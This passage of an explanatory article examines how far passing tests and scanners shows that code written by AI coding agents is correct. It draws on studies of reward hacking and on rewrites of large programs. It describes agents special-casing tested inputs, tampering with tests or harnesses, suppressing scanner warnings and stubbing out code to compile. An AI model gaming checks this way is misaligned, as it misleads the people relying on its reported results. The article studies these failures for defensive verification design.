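# How much assurance automated test and scanner gates give when coding agents optimize to pass them

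## What a test or scanner gate checks, and how an agent can pass it with faulty code

An automated gate is a check that code must pass before a team accepts it or merges it into the shared version of a program. Most gates use tests, scanners or both. A test suite is a set of programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A scanner, or static analysis tool, looks for defects and security flaws in the code without running it. Programmers built these checks to catch their own mistakes and one another's. Coding agents now write much of the code being checked. These are AI systems that read a task, edit files and run commands, and they usually run the tests several times before they finish. AI developers also use these gates in training, where the model earns a reward for passing. In both settings, the author of the code is trying to pass the gate,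 which can change how much assurance a pass gives.

### Tests, oracles and harnesses

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, explain the parts of a test using a function that should return true for leap years and false for all others. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except century years, which must also be divisible by 400, so 1900 was not a leap year. Testing the function on 1900 requires the input, the function, the output it returns, and an oracle, which is whatever determines that the correct output is false. The oracle is the hard part because, for most real programs, nobody has the correct answers in advance.

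An oracle can be an expected value typed into the test, a second program that does the same job, or a person who looks at the output. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, compare all of these with an imaginary "ground truth" that always gives the right answer. A sound oracle accepts only correct behavior, and a complete one accepts all correct behavior. In general, no oracle is both. An oracle can also take its answers from the code it is meant to check. If a programmer writes the test for 1900 by running a faulty function and copying down the result, the test will expect true and keep accepting the fault. Mughal and Bilal therefore class existing tests as a record of what the code currently does, unless the tests are based on an outside requirement.

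Even a perfect oracle can check a program's behavior only on the inputs that someone chose. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, therefore distinguish plausible patches from correct ones. A patch (a change to existing code) is plausible if it passes a particular test suite, and correct if the program then behaves as intended on everything it has to handle.

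The harness, the software that runs the tests and records the verdict, can fail even when the tests are good. Wu and colleagues recall early experiments in which automatic repair tools patched the PHP interpreter. The harness ran in such a way that the patched interpreter helped determine whether its own tests passed.

A merge gate uses such results to decide whether a change can be merged. On GitHub, a widely used site for storing and sharing code, a team can require certain checks and have a change merge automatically once it meets every requirement. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a required check must end as successful, skipped or neutral, so a check can satisfy the rule without running. Any person or program with write access can also set a check's status, unless the team accepts that status only from one named service.

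For a scanner gate, the team picks a tool and the lowest alert severity that will block a merge. GitHub's *Set merge protection* lists security alert thresholds from critical alerts only to all alerts. Under GitHub's *Code scanning merge protection*, an alert blocks a merge only if every line it points to is in the change. A clean result at the "high or higher" setting therefore means that one tool, using its own rules, raised no high or critical alert about the changed lines. A scanner whose rules cover only database queries and memory use would not flag a faulty leap-year function.

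### What a coding agent does with the tests

A coding agent is a language model inside a loop. In Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's agent Codex, the surrounding software sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message or a request to run a tool, such as a command. The software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This goes on until the model stops requesting tools. (Both OpenAI and Anthropic call this surrounding software a harness as well; here the word keeps its older meaning, the software that runs the tests.)

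The tests supply much of the information in that loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who asks the agent to fix failing tests. The agent might run the suite, read the errors, search for and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the suite again. In the simplest arrangement, the work stops when the model judges that it has finished. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes what the user then receives as "something it believes works".

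Visible tests are tests that the agent can read or run while it works. They guide the agent as it writes the code, and a team may also want to use them as evidence that the code is right. Wu and colleagues argue that once a test result has influenced which patch the agent submits, the test no longer counts as unseen evidence. Held-out tests avoid this problem because the agent cannot reach them and they run only on the finished code. A patch that passes visible tests can still fail held-out ones. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs in which an agent built on the model Qwen3.6-27B passed a test that it had chosen to run. In 52% of the runs, the agent had picked the same file or module that the held-out tests belong to, and 28% of those patches still failed the held-out tests.

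### Routes to a false pass

A false pass is faulty code that a gate accepts. Suppose the gate for the leap-year function has two tests, which expect false for 2023 and true for 2024. Four versions of the function pass both tests.

| Version of the function | 2023 | 2024 | 1900 | 2028 | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full rule | false | true | false | true | It is correct |
| True if the year divides by 4 | false | true | **true** | true | No test covers a century year |
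| True only for 2024 | false | true | false | **false** | It matches the tested inputs |
| Always false | false | **false** | false | **false** | Someone changed the 2024 test to expect false |

(Bold marks a wrong answer.)

The second version fails on behavior nobody tested. A hurried person could easily write it without bad intent. Testers look for such gaps by planting small faults, or mutants, in correct code and checking whether any test fails. Whether this version is faulty depends on the requirement. Checking only whether the year is divisible by 4 gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, so a program that handles only current dates could use it safely.

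The third version is an example of special-casing, which means writing code that gives the expected answer on the tested inputs without doing the general task. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, built a set of programming problems that makes this easy. The agent works in a folder that holds the problem, a file for its solution, a file of test cases and the script that runs them, and it may read or edit any of these. Hiding the test file would not fully prevent special-casing. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) has a separate category for agents that special-case a worked example from the task description without opening any file. For example, an agent could special-case 2024 if the task description mentioned it as a leap year.

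There is no sharp line between special-casing and an honest but incomplete attempt. Gabor and colleagues place "heuristic solutions" between the two, such as code that solves small inputs by brute force and returns a fixed answer for all large ones. They count these as misaligned behavior but not as reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to reward. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses a different definition, which includes partial solutions that pass the visible checks but fail on hidden data. Counts of special-casing from different studies may therefore not be directly comparable.

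The last version in the table passes by test tampering, which means changing the tests or the harness so that they report success. A function that always returns false passes the altered test in the table, while one that implements the full rule would fail it. If the agent rewrites the harness to report success every time, any function passes. An edit to a test file is weak evidence of tampering by itself, because programmers often want new tests along with new code. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, the agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps because the tasks called for it. The study screened for narrower signs, including deleted assertions (the lines that state the expected result) and markers that tell the harness to skip a test. It found no added skip markers. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes how a small coding model was trained, also flags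 patches that weaken an existing test and submissions that change only test files.

Tampering with a test removes the reason to believe its verdict, but it does not show that the code is wrong. In one run that Gabor and colleagues describe, Google's Gemini changed the test script before its last test run, and its solution was correct even by the original script.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, distinguishes ordinary false passes, which arise passively from gaps in the tests, from reward hacking, in which the agent actively exploits a weakness. A gap that affects only a rarely used input may do little harm while nobody is looking for it, but may do more once an agent has a reason to find it.

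In answer retrieval, the agent finds an existing solution when the task was to work one out, for instance by looking up the original fix on the internet. This is separate from passing with faulty code, because the retrieved code may be entirely correct. A team that wants a working leap-year function has little reason to object if the agent copies the one in a standard library (licensing aside), but a researcher testing whether the agent can write such functions learns nothing from the pass. *The Verification Horizon* counts retrieval as a false positive at the level of behavior, which makes sense for training models, but including such cases in a count of faulty code would be misleading.

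Faulty code can pass a scanner gate in similar ways. The scanner may have no rule for the flaw. The agent may also rewrite the code so that a rule no longer matches but the flaw remains, or add a suppression, which is an instruction to the scanner not to report a warning.

### How far a pass should raise confidence

The US standards institute NIST defines assurance, in wording adapted from an international standard, as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. For a gate the claim is that the code is correct, so the assurance from a pass is the amount by which it should raise confidence in that claim. Three quantities determine it. Let c be the share of submissions that are correct, m the false-pass rate (the share of faulty submissions that the gate accepts) and r the false-rejection rate (the share of correct submissions that it refuses). Bayes' theorem then gives

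P(correct | pass) = c(1 − r) / [c(1 − r) + (1 − c)m]

The top line is the share of all submissions that are correct and pass, and the bottom line is the share that pass, whether correct or not.

If 70 of 100 submissions are correct and the gate never refuses correct code, then c = 0.7 and r = 0. With m = 0.2, the gate accepts the 70 correct submissions and 6 of the 30 faulty ones, so about 92% of accepted submissions are correct (70 of 76). With m = 0.8, it accepts 24 faulty ones, and the share drops to about 74% (70 of 94). Without a gate, the share would be 70%, so the first gate raises it by about 22 percentage points and the second by about 4, although a pass looks the same in both cases.

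A moderate rate of false rejections lowers assurance only slightly. With m = 0.2, raising r from 0 to 0.2 reduces the share of passing submissions that are correct from 92% to 90%, though the gate then rejects 14 of the 70 correct submissions. False rejections may also lead an agent to special-case the tests. Some problems in *EvilGenie* have several valid answers, but the tests accept only one, chosen arbitrarily, and Gabor and colleagues saw much more reward hacking on those problems.

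A pass raises confidence only if faulty code passes less often than correct code, meaning m is smaller than 1 − r. This is not guaranteed when an AI model writes the tests, because the tests may be wrong. For this reason, *BACE* (2026), a method that generates code and tests together, treats a pass as noisy evidence. *CVeDRL* (2026), a paper on training models to check code, derives under simplified assumptions that passing a generated test raises confidence only if the chance that the test's expected answer is valid exceeds 1/(1 + coverage). Coverage is the average share of the code's branches that the tests execute. At 80% coverage, the threshold is about 56%.

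The same formula applies to scanners, and c can dominate the result. *Bayesian Statistics in Software Engineering* (2016) considers a hypothetical static analyzer that correctly classifies 99% of programs with a given error and 99% of programs without it. If only 1% of programs are free of the error, a program that the analyzer reports as clean has a 50% chance of being free of it.

m differs from the share of passing code that is wrong. In the second example above, m is 80%, but only about 26% of accepted submissions are faulty because most submissions were correct. If only 30% of submissions were correct, an m of about 15% would produce the same 26%. When a study reports the share of passing patches that turned out wrong, it is reporting the result of the formula, and calculating m from that result also requires c.

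To estimate m directly, researchers need code they already know is faulty. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) assembles correct and incorrect patches for 619 tasks. It measures the share of incorrect patches that a test suite rejects and the share of correct patches that it accepts, which correspond to 1 − m and 1 − r. Wu and colleagues point out that the labels come from the official tests of the benchmarks (standard task collections) that supplied the patches, so a faulty patch that passed those tests is labeled correct.

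### Optimizing within one task and in training

The formula treats m as fixed, but an agent can change it, because m depends on which faults the submissions contain. In the example with m = 0.2, 70 of the 100 submissions are correct and pass, 6 are faulty and pass, and 24 fail. If the agent can run the tests itself, it can revise those 24 until they pass too. The pass rate is then 100% whether the agent repairs the code or special-cases the tests, but 94 of the accepted submissions are correct if it repairs all 24 properly, and only 70 are if it special-cases all 24. Among the submissions that reach the gate, m has risen to 1, because the agent held back everything that would have failed. A pass at the merge then adds no information, so any confidence has to come from how the agent got the code to pass or from tests it could not see.

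Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. Wu and colleagues discuss an experiment on 449 tasks in which 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first patches passed a set of generated tests, but 50 of those failed withheld tests. After a round of refinement against the generated tests, 251 patches passed them, and 64 of those failed the withheld tests.

This is optimization within one task, and it changes the code but not the model. Training changes the model itself. A developer has the model attempt many tasks, runs the tests on each attempt, and adjusts the model's weights so that whatever led to a pass becomes more likely next time. The model gets better at debugging if it passed by debugging carefully, but if it passed by looking up the original fix, it does more of that, including on later tasks with different tests. *The Verification Horizon* describes a training run with this second problem,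 in which the share of attempts that passed the tests could stay high while the share that passed without a detected shortcut fell sharply late in the run. A team that uses a model trained on test passes for its own code faces both kinds of optimization, because the model brings tendencies from training and then revises its code against whatever tests the team lets it run.

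## Three views of what a passed gate proves

Developers and researchers disagree about how much a pass proves when agents optimize for it. Some hold that a large, mature test suite gives enough assurance to let agents work with little human review. Others see every gate as a proxy for what people want, and expect any fixed gate to lose value as developers optimize agents against it. A third group considers a pass good evidence if it comes from material the agent could not access and if people keep different kinds of evidence separate.

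### The case for a mature test suite

Checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) gives the example of sudoku, where a puzzle can take a long time to solve but anyone can check a finished grid by counting the numbers. If a team has an equally reliable check for its code, an agent can keep trying until the code passes, and nobody has to read every line.

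Rewriting a program in another language comes close to this situation, because the new version should behave like the old one. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) therefore describes the existing application as a specification for the agents. Existing tests can preserve the old program's faults, but the team wants to keep most of its behavior.

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, gives a detailed account of one such project. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript and building software with it. Its developers had written 535,496 lines of it in the language Zig. Sumner, its creator, wanted to move to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that were causing crashes. In May 2026 he had up to 64 Claude agents at a time do the translation, and he merged the result after 11 days. (Sumner works at Anthropic, which develops Claude and acquired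 Bun in 2025.)

Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so the same suite could run against both versions. On Linux it makes nearly 1.4 million comparisons in 60,624 tests. Once the code compiled and ran, the agents cut the number of failing test files from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the new version when every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He reports that the project skipped or deleted no tests, and he checked by hand that they were running. One test had failed because of an improvement. It required an error on data nested 25,000 levels deep, but the Rust version used less memory for such data and read it successfully.

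The tests were one of several checks. Two more Claude instances reviewed each change, seeing only the change and having been told to assume it was wrong. They caught, for example, code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice. Sumner also read much of the new code side by side with the old. After the merge, the code went through 11 rounds of automated security review and was fuzzed continuously, meaning it was run on huge numbers of generated inputs. The fuzzing led to about 15 proposed fixes. Willison (2026), a developer outside the project, called the whole process "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". Bun is therefore evidence for a mature suite combined with a great deal of machine review and some human review, and it cannot show how well the suite would have worked alone.

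Even so, Sumner knows of 19 regressions, meaning things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. His team has fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently:

- In Zig, a call inside an assertion always runs. In the Rust version, the assertion disappeared from release builds together with the call inside it, which broke automatic page updates for some web developers. Debug builds worked.
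- Bun crashed when it read certain text files with an odd number of bytes. The Zig version had ignored the last byte.
- An agent had left a placeholder value of 64 in the code that stores long file names. This cut the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects reached. The comment beside the value described it as a stand-in.

By the strict definition, this was a false pass, but that standard may be too strict for a program of this size. Version 1.4.0, the first in Rust, fixes 128 bugs that were still present in the last Zig version, and those bugs had presumably got past much the same suite. The more useful claim is that the new version was good enough to replace the old one, and the evidence for that is fairly strong. Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June 2026, and Sumner writes that barely anyone noticed. Willison confirmed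 the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy. But Claude Code probably uses only part of what Bun can do, and the 19 regressions are a minimum because they include only those that people have found.

GitHub more gradually replaced the Copilot runtime, the software that manages sessions, tools and model calls for its coding assistant. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, describes an 800,000-line Rust rewrite that was not affordable before agents. Agents wrote most of it in about 14.5 weeks, and Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that no human read all of it. Throughout the migration, the team ran existing end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole program, against the new code, according to Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*. The team replaced the old program piece by piece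 in 128 changes, and InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) lists human review alongside the automated tests. There were 135 releases along the way, according to Engineer's Codex. Each release put a limited amount of new code into use, so a fault that the tests missed could appear while the team had little new code to search for the cause.

People who work this way also recognize its limits. Engineer's Codex warns that an old system's hidden behavior "is exactly what agents miss". Anthropic faced this problem when it moved the service through which customers reach its models from Python to Rust. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week, but users of a live system often depend on quirks that no test covers. The company therefore used the old service to verify the new one, and teams of agents found and fixed the differences. A team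 that asks an agent for a new feature has no old program to compare it with, and its test suite was not written with that feature in mind.

### The case that every fixed gate loses value

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team argues that the sudoku intuition, that a solution is easier to check than to find, no longer fits coding agents. Agents can now produce complex solutions fairly easily, and checking them reliably is harder.

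In this argument, a computer cannot measure what people want from a program, so every gate measures a substitute, such as whether certain tests pass. The substitute is incomplete because people often cannot say everything they expect until they see a program do something else. For example, some of the tasks that the Qwen Team draws from GitHub have instructions of a few words, and others refer to private discussions that the agent cannot read. Some of the tests check behavior unrelated to the task, or require an exact output that includes the original programmer's typing error.

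The Qwen Team also cites Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behavior. This supports the argument only weakly, because a gate has to judge particular programs, and people can prove some of those correct. The difficulty of specifying what "correct" means is the stronger reason to doubt that a perfect gate is possible.

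Optimization then makes the gap between the gate and the intent matter more. Early in training, the easiest way to pass more tests may be to write better code. As the model becomes more capable, it also gets better at finding cases where the tests and the intent differ, and a reward based on the tests is the same whether the model exploits those cases or writes better code. The Qwen Team calls reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective". A gate can also lose value without any cheating if almost every attempt passes, because the result no longer separates better code from worse and the model has nothing more to learn from it.

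"Inevitable" may be too strong, because a model's skill at writing correct code could grow faster than its skill at exploiting gaps in the tests. A larger share of its passes would then be sound, even with the same tests. The argument establishes that the pressure exists, but the size of its effect has to be measured.

The team judges a verifier (its word for a gate or anything else that assesses the work) by three criteria:

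- **Scalability:** whether it can produce verdicts cheaply enough for training.
- **Faithfulness:** how much of the user's real intent its verdicts reflect.
- **Robustness:** whether its verdicts stay faithful on varied and hostile inputs, and as the model being judged gets stronger.

Most existing methods meet only two of the three criteria. Unit tests, which check small parts of a program, are cheap and relatively robust but capture "only a thin layer of intent". Language models used as judges are cheap and can consider more of the intent, but a stronger model can learn to exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust but too slow and expensive to use at scale. This survey of current methods doesn't prove that no method could meet all three criteria. Its rating of tests as relatively robust is also hard to reconcile with the team's own observation that stronger models retrieve solutions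 and tamper with tests.

If no verifier has all three qualities, developers have to combine several and keep rebuilding them as models improve. The Qwen Team's combination includes tests, a filter for badly specified tasks, monitoring of the agent's behavior, and AI evaluators that inspect the finished code. The team reports that monitoring during training sharply reduced shortcuts. On this view, how much a pass proves depends on the date and the model, since a test suite that was a good guide to one model's code may not be as useful for its successor's.

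The Bun project contains a small example of this pattern. When Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile, some replaced the functions that had errors with stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. They also began to add long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behavior stopped within hours. Someone who trusts mature suites can take this as a sign that such problems are easy to fix. Someone who accepts the Qwen Team's argument could instead conclude that compiling was a proxy for working code, that the agents found the gap between the two, and that a person had to notice it and change the gate.

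However, this argument is about training, and most teams do not train the models they use. A model that was never trained on a team's private test suite has had no chance to learn that suite's particular gaps. How far the argument applies to an ordinary merge gate therefore depends on the habits the model learned in other training and on how it uses the tests it can run.

### The case for evidence the agent cannot reach

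*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) focuses on who controls the evidence. In many setups, the agent can change the files, logs and even the transcript that people later use to judge its work. Ghosh proposes checking the agent only against a record it cannot edit, never against its own account of what it did.

The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where it may read, write and run anything, including the visible tests. A program outside the sandbox logs each tool call and adds a cryptographic signature, so any later change to the log is detectable. When the agent finishes, the host computer stops the sandbox, copies the files out, and runs hidden tests on the copy in a fresh environment. The verdict is also signed, and others can recompute it from the stored evidence. They still have to trust the host, and Ghosh acknowledges that outsiders have only his word that the signing keys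 stayed on it.

This arrangement blocks one route to a false pass almost completely. An agent gains nothing by rewriting the visible tests or the harness, because the deciding tests run elsewhere. It does not stop special-casing, which is how every cheating run in Ghosh's main experiments passed. Hidden tests can catch special-casing only if they cover the general behavior. Fixed rules applied to the record caught only about half of those cheating runs, while a language model acting as judge caught them all. Ghosh concludes that a judge is still needed and should read the record.

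Wu and colleagues, who study program repair, also want visible and held-out tests kept apart. But they consider "independent" too vague a label even for held-out tests, because a test can be independent in one respect and not in another. Suppose a model treats every fourth year as a leap year. If the same model writes both the function and a hidden test, the test will wrongly expect 1900 to be a leap year, and the faulty function will pass even though the agent never saw the test. A test written by people could lack independence in a different way, if it was in the model's training data.

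They therefore propose recording five things about each verdict without combining them into a score, because strength in one does not automatically make up for weakness in another. The right-hand column below applies their profile to the pass that led Sumner to merge Bun.

| What to record | What it covers | The Bun merge |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance and exposure | Who wrote the tests, and whether the agent saw them or their results | An existing suite, which the agents ran until it passed |
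| Behavioral scope | Which inputs and features the tests cover | Very broad, but with gaps that let 19 known regressions through |
| Oracle | Where the expected results come from, and whether the code and the tests share a source | Mostly the behavior of the Zig version |
| Execution integrity | Whether the tests really ran as intended | Strong: no skipped tests, and a check by hand |
| Adjudication | Who decides whether a discrepancy is a fault | Sumner and his team |

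The profile records separately whether the tests were broad and ran properly and whether the agents had been working to pass them. "All tests passed" does not distinguish the two. The Bun suite was broad and ran properly, but the agents had used it as their target for days, and Sumner describes no comparable set of tests held back for the end. Fuzzing and real-world use later checked the code in ways the agents had not seen. We don't know whether such a profile helps teams make better decisions. Wu and colleagues have not tested whether different people would fill it in the same way, or how it affects reviewers' work.

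### Where the predictions differ

Nobody cited here claims that tests catch everything, and even Sumner also used reviewers. But the three views lead to different expectations on the six questions below, which the following sections cover in order. Most entries are inferences from the arguments, not forecasts by the people named above.

| Question | If a mature suite is enough | If every fixed gate loses value | If protected evidence is what counts |
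|---|---|---|---|
| Which faults do test suites miss? | Large, old suites miss few important ones | Detecting planted faults says little about the gaps an agent will find | Coverage and mutation scores describe a suite's scope, but not whether the agent worked from its tests |
| How often is AI-written code that passes wrong? | Rarely with broad suites, more often with small ones | Often, because tests capture only part of the intent | More often after visible tests than after held-out ones |
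| What is a clean scanner report worth? | A good deal, if the rules are well established | Less over time, as agents learn to write code that the rules miss | Something, if the agent cannot suppress warnings, and only for flaws that the rules cover |
| How often do agents game tests? | Seldom, and clear instructions mostly stop it | More often wherever gaming is rewarded | Often enough to matter where they can reach the tests; special-casing continues elsewhere |
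| Does more optimization weaken a pass? | Little, because extra attempts mostly fix real faults | Yes, for any gate that stays the same | Yes for visible tests, much less for tests whose contents and results stay hidden |
| Which gates hold up? | Large existing suites with automated review | Gates that developers keep rebuilding | Hidden tests run outside the agent's reach, with a judge reading a protected record |

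Evidence on how optimization affects held-out tests would best distinguish the last two views. If passing these tests remained equally good evidence as models became more capable, developers would have less reason to keep rebuilding their gates. If faulty code passed them more and more often, keeping the tests hidden from agents would not be enough. Confidence in mature suites depends more on their size and age, and it would be weaker if large, long-used suites let through about as much faulty code as the small sets of tests in research benchmarks.

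## What coverage and mutation studies show about faults that test suites miss

Nobody has a complete list of the faults that a test suite misses in a real program, so researchers study them indirectly. Some measure how much of the code the tests run. Others plant faults and count how many make a test fail, or examine the tests that missed bugs developers later found. Much of this research predates coding agents, but gaps in a test suite let faulty code through whether a person or an agent wrote it.

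### Running a line without checking it

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, compare three kinds of coverage, each harder to satisfy than the one before:

- **Statement coverage** is the share of the program's executable statements that the tests run.
- **Decision coverage** is the share of its branches that the tests take. An "if" has two branches, so a suite that only ever makes the condition true covers half of them.
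- **Modified condition coverage** looks inside each decision at the separate conditions that make it up. A close relative, MC/DC, requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome by itself. US aviation rules demand MC/DC for the most critical aircraft software.

A test cannot detect a fault in code that it never runs, so low coverage is a reliable warning. High coverage is weaker evidence that a suite would catch faults, because a test can run a line without checking what the line did. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) gives an example. A small program stores a number that starts at 0, with one function that adds to the number and another that reports whether it is even. The only test adds 6 and expects the answer "even". It runs every statement and branch, but it would still pass if the adding function were empty, because 0 is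 even too.

The leap-year function from the first section has a similar problem. The whole rule fits on one line, where `%` gives the remainder after division:

`y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)`

Tests on 2023 and 2024 run this line and produce both possible answers, so statement and decision coverage are both 100%. But most programming languages stop evaluating a condition once the answer is settled. Evaluation stops after the first comparison for 2023 and after the second for 2024, so neither test reaches the rule about 400.

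### Planting faults on purpose

Mutation analysis measures whether tests react when the code is wrong. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus or a missing statement. It then runs the test suite on every copy. If a test that passed on the original fails on the copy, the suite has "killed" that mutant. Otherwise the mutant survives. The mutation score is

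killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

where an equivalent mutant is one that behaves exactly like the original.

The table shows seven mutants of the leap-year rule and the first test that kills each one when the tests run in the order 2023, 2024, 1900, 2000.

| Change | Resulting rule | First test to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the first comparison | `y % 4 != 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)` | 2023 |
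| Flip the second comparison | `y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 == 0 or y % 400 == 0)` | 2024 |
| Flip the third comparison | `y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 != 0)` | 1900 |
| Turn the outer "and" into "or" | `y % 4 == 0 or (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)` | 2023 |
| Turn the inner "or" into "and" | `y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 and y % 400 == 0)` | 2024 |
| Delete everything in the bracket | `y % 4 == 0` | 1900 |
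| Delete only the 400 rule | `y % 4 == 0 and y % 100 != 0` | 2000 |

Tests on 2023 and 2024 cover the line completely but kill only four of the seven mutants, a score of 57%. Adding 1900 kills two more, and adding 2000 kills the last. A programmer can also use each surviving mutant to find a test that would improve the suite. In this small case MC/DC would have led to the same four tests, because each year in the order 2023, 2024, 1900, 2000 differs from the one before in exactly one condition, and the answer changes each time.

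Equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original code, complicate the score. If the tool removes only the two parentheses, Python groups the conditions differently, but the answer is the same for every year because any year divisible by 400 is also divisible by 4. No test can kill this mutant, so it should not count against the suite. No program can recognize all equivalent mutants, and sorting them by hand is slow and error-prone. Studies therefore handle them differently, which makes it risky to compare scores across studies.

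Real faults are often more complex than a flipped comparison. The usual reason for expecting mutants to be informative anyway is the coupling effect, which means that tests that catch small faults tend to catch complex ones as well. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) defines a complex fault as coupled to a set of simple faults if any test that detects all the simple ones also detects the complex one. For example, the test on 1900 that kills the mutant without a bracket would also expose a more complex mistake about century years.

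### Does higher coverage mean fewer missed faults?

Inozemtseva and Holmes tested whether a suite's coverage predicts how many mutants it kills. They took five Java systems of 80,000 to 724,000 lines and built new suites by drawing tests at random from each system's existing suite. They made 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on, for 31,000 in all.

Inozemtseva and Holmes found that coverage and the share of mutants killed were closely correlated when they ignored the size of the test suite. The rank correlations were between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 would mean that ordering the suites by coverage also orders them by mutants killed. But a larger suite tends to cover more code and kill more mutants because it contains more tests. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was low to moderate. For the date library Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero, while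 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft Office files, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted the share of mutants killed no better than statement coverage did. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps developers find untested code but is a poor target.

The study by Inozemtseva and Holmes cannot show how much a full suite misses. To avoid sorting mutants by hand, they counted every mutant that a system's full suite failed to kill as equivalent, so the full suite always scores 100%. This rule removed 35% of the mutants in Apache POI, where the suite ran only 67% of the statements, so many of the removed mutants were probably real faults in code that no test reached.

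Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*, viewed coverage more favorably. They argued that developers seldom choose between several suites for one program and usually want to know whether the one they have is good enough. They therefore compared over 200 open-source Java projects, using the tests that came with them. Statement coverage was the best predictor of the share of mutants killed. Estimating that share as 0.87 times the statement coverage gave an R² of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit. For tool-generated suites, R² was 0.72.

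The 0.94 somewhat overstates how well the line fits. Gopinath and colleagues forced the line through zero, so the usual formula compares it with a prediction of zero for every project, which is easy to beat. The rank correlation, which does not have this problem, was still 0.82. A more serious limit for teams with a strict gate is that only 41 of the projects had statement coverage of 80% or more, and coverage was much worse at ranking projects within that group.

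The two results are compatible because coverage distinguishes a project that tests most of its code from one that tests little, but is less useful for comparing two test suites of equal size for the same program.

*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), a joint paper by researchers from both sides, objects to holding suite size fixed. Developers write tests to exercise a feature or expose a bug, and the size of the suite is a by-product. Size and coverage are also so closely linked that fixing size removes much of the variation in coverage. This weakens the correlation between coverage and fault detection, even if larger suites find more faults because their coverage is better.

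Chen and colleagues instead built test suites incrementally, as a developer might. For each of 231 real faults in Java programs, they went through the existing tests in random order and kept a test only if it raised coverage. They then repeated the process, keeping only tests that killed a new mutant, and compared both kinds of suite with random suites of equal size. Both methods beat random choice. Coverage was at least as good a guide as mutants while there was still code left to cover, and using coverage first and mutants afterward worked best.

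They also shrank suites that could detect a fault, keeping only enough tests to preserve either coverage or the mutation score. Most of the suites that preserved the mutation score could still detect the fault, but those that preserved only coverage lost much of that ability. Two suites can therefore have the same coverage while one finds many more real faults, and a gate that only requires a certain level of coverage would accept either.

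### Bugs that well-tested projects missed

Just and colleagues collected 357 real faults that developers had found and fixed in five open-source Java programs, including Joda Time and a JavaScript compiler. These programs had more than 20,000 tests between them, and the existing tests had missed all of these faults. After finding each fault, the developers had added or strengthened at least one test to expose it. The study compared the suite with and without each such test, which gave 480 pairs of suites.

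In 258 of the 480 pairs, the new test did not raise statement coverage in the part of the program that the fix changed. The old suite had already run the same code and missed the fault, so a coverage report would not have shown that a test was missing.

The mutation score did better than coverage, though often not by much. In 153 of those 258 pairs, the new test killed at least one additional mutant. In the other 105, neither coverage nor the mutation score rose when the suite became able to detect a real bug. The average gain across all 258 pairs was two mutants, which raises the score by roughly a third of a percentage point when there are about 640 mutants per fault. A team that watched only the overall score could easily miss a change that small, even though examining the individual surviving mutants would have led it to the right part of the code.

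73% of the faults were coupled to mutants that common tools produce. Better tools could produce mutants coupled to some of the others. In one of these faults, a programmer had looked for the first dot in a name instead of the last, and a tool could be extended to plant that mistake. Just and colleagues could think of no suitable kind of mutant for 17% of the faults. More than half of these involved a wrong algorithm, which the developers had to change or rewrite. In one of the rarer cases, a program checked whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them and checking whether the result was zero. This fails when both numbers are so small that the computer rounds their product down to zero.

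An agent that misunderstands its task is likely to write a wrong algorithm, so mutants may represent its mistakes less well than they represent typos. This is a guess based on the types of fault, because the study included no code written by agents. The study also started from bugs that developers had found, so it does not measure how often a passing change to these programs was faulty. It is still evidence against the idea that large, old test suites leave only trivial gaps, because somebody thought each of these bugs was worth reporting and fixing.

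### Code that could disappear without a failed test

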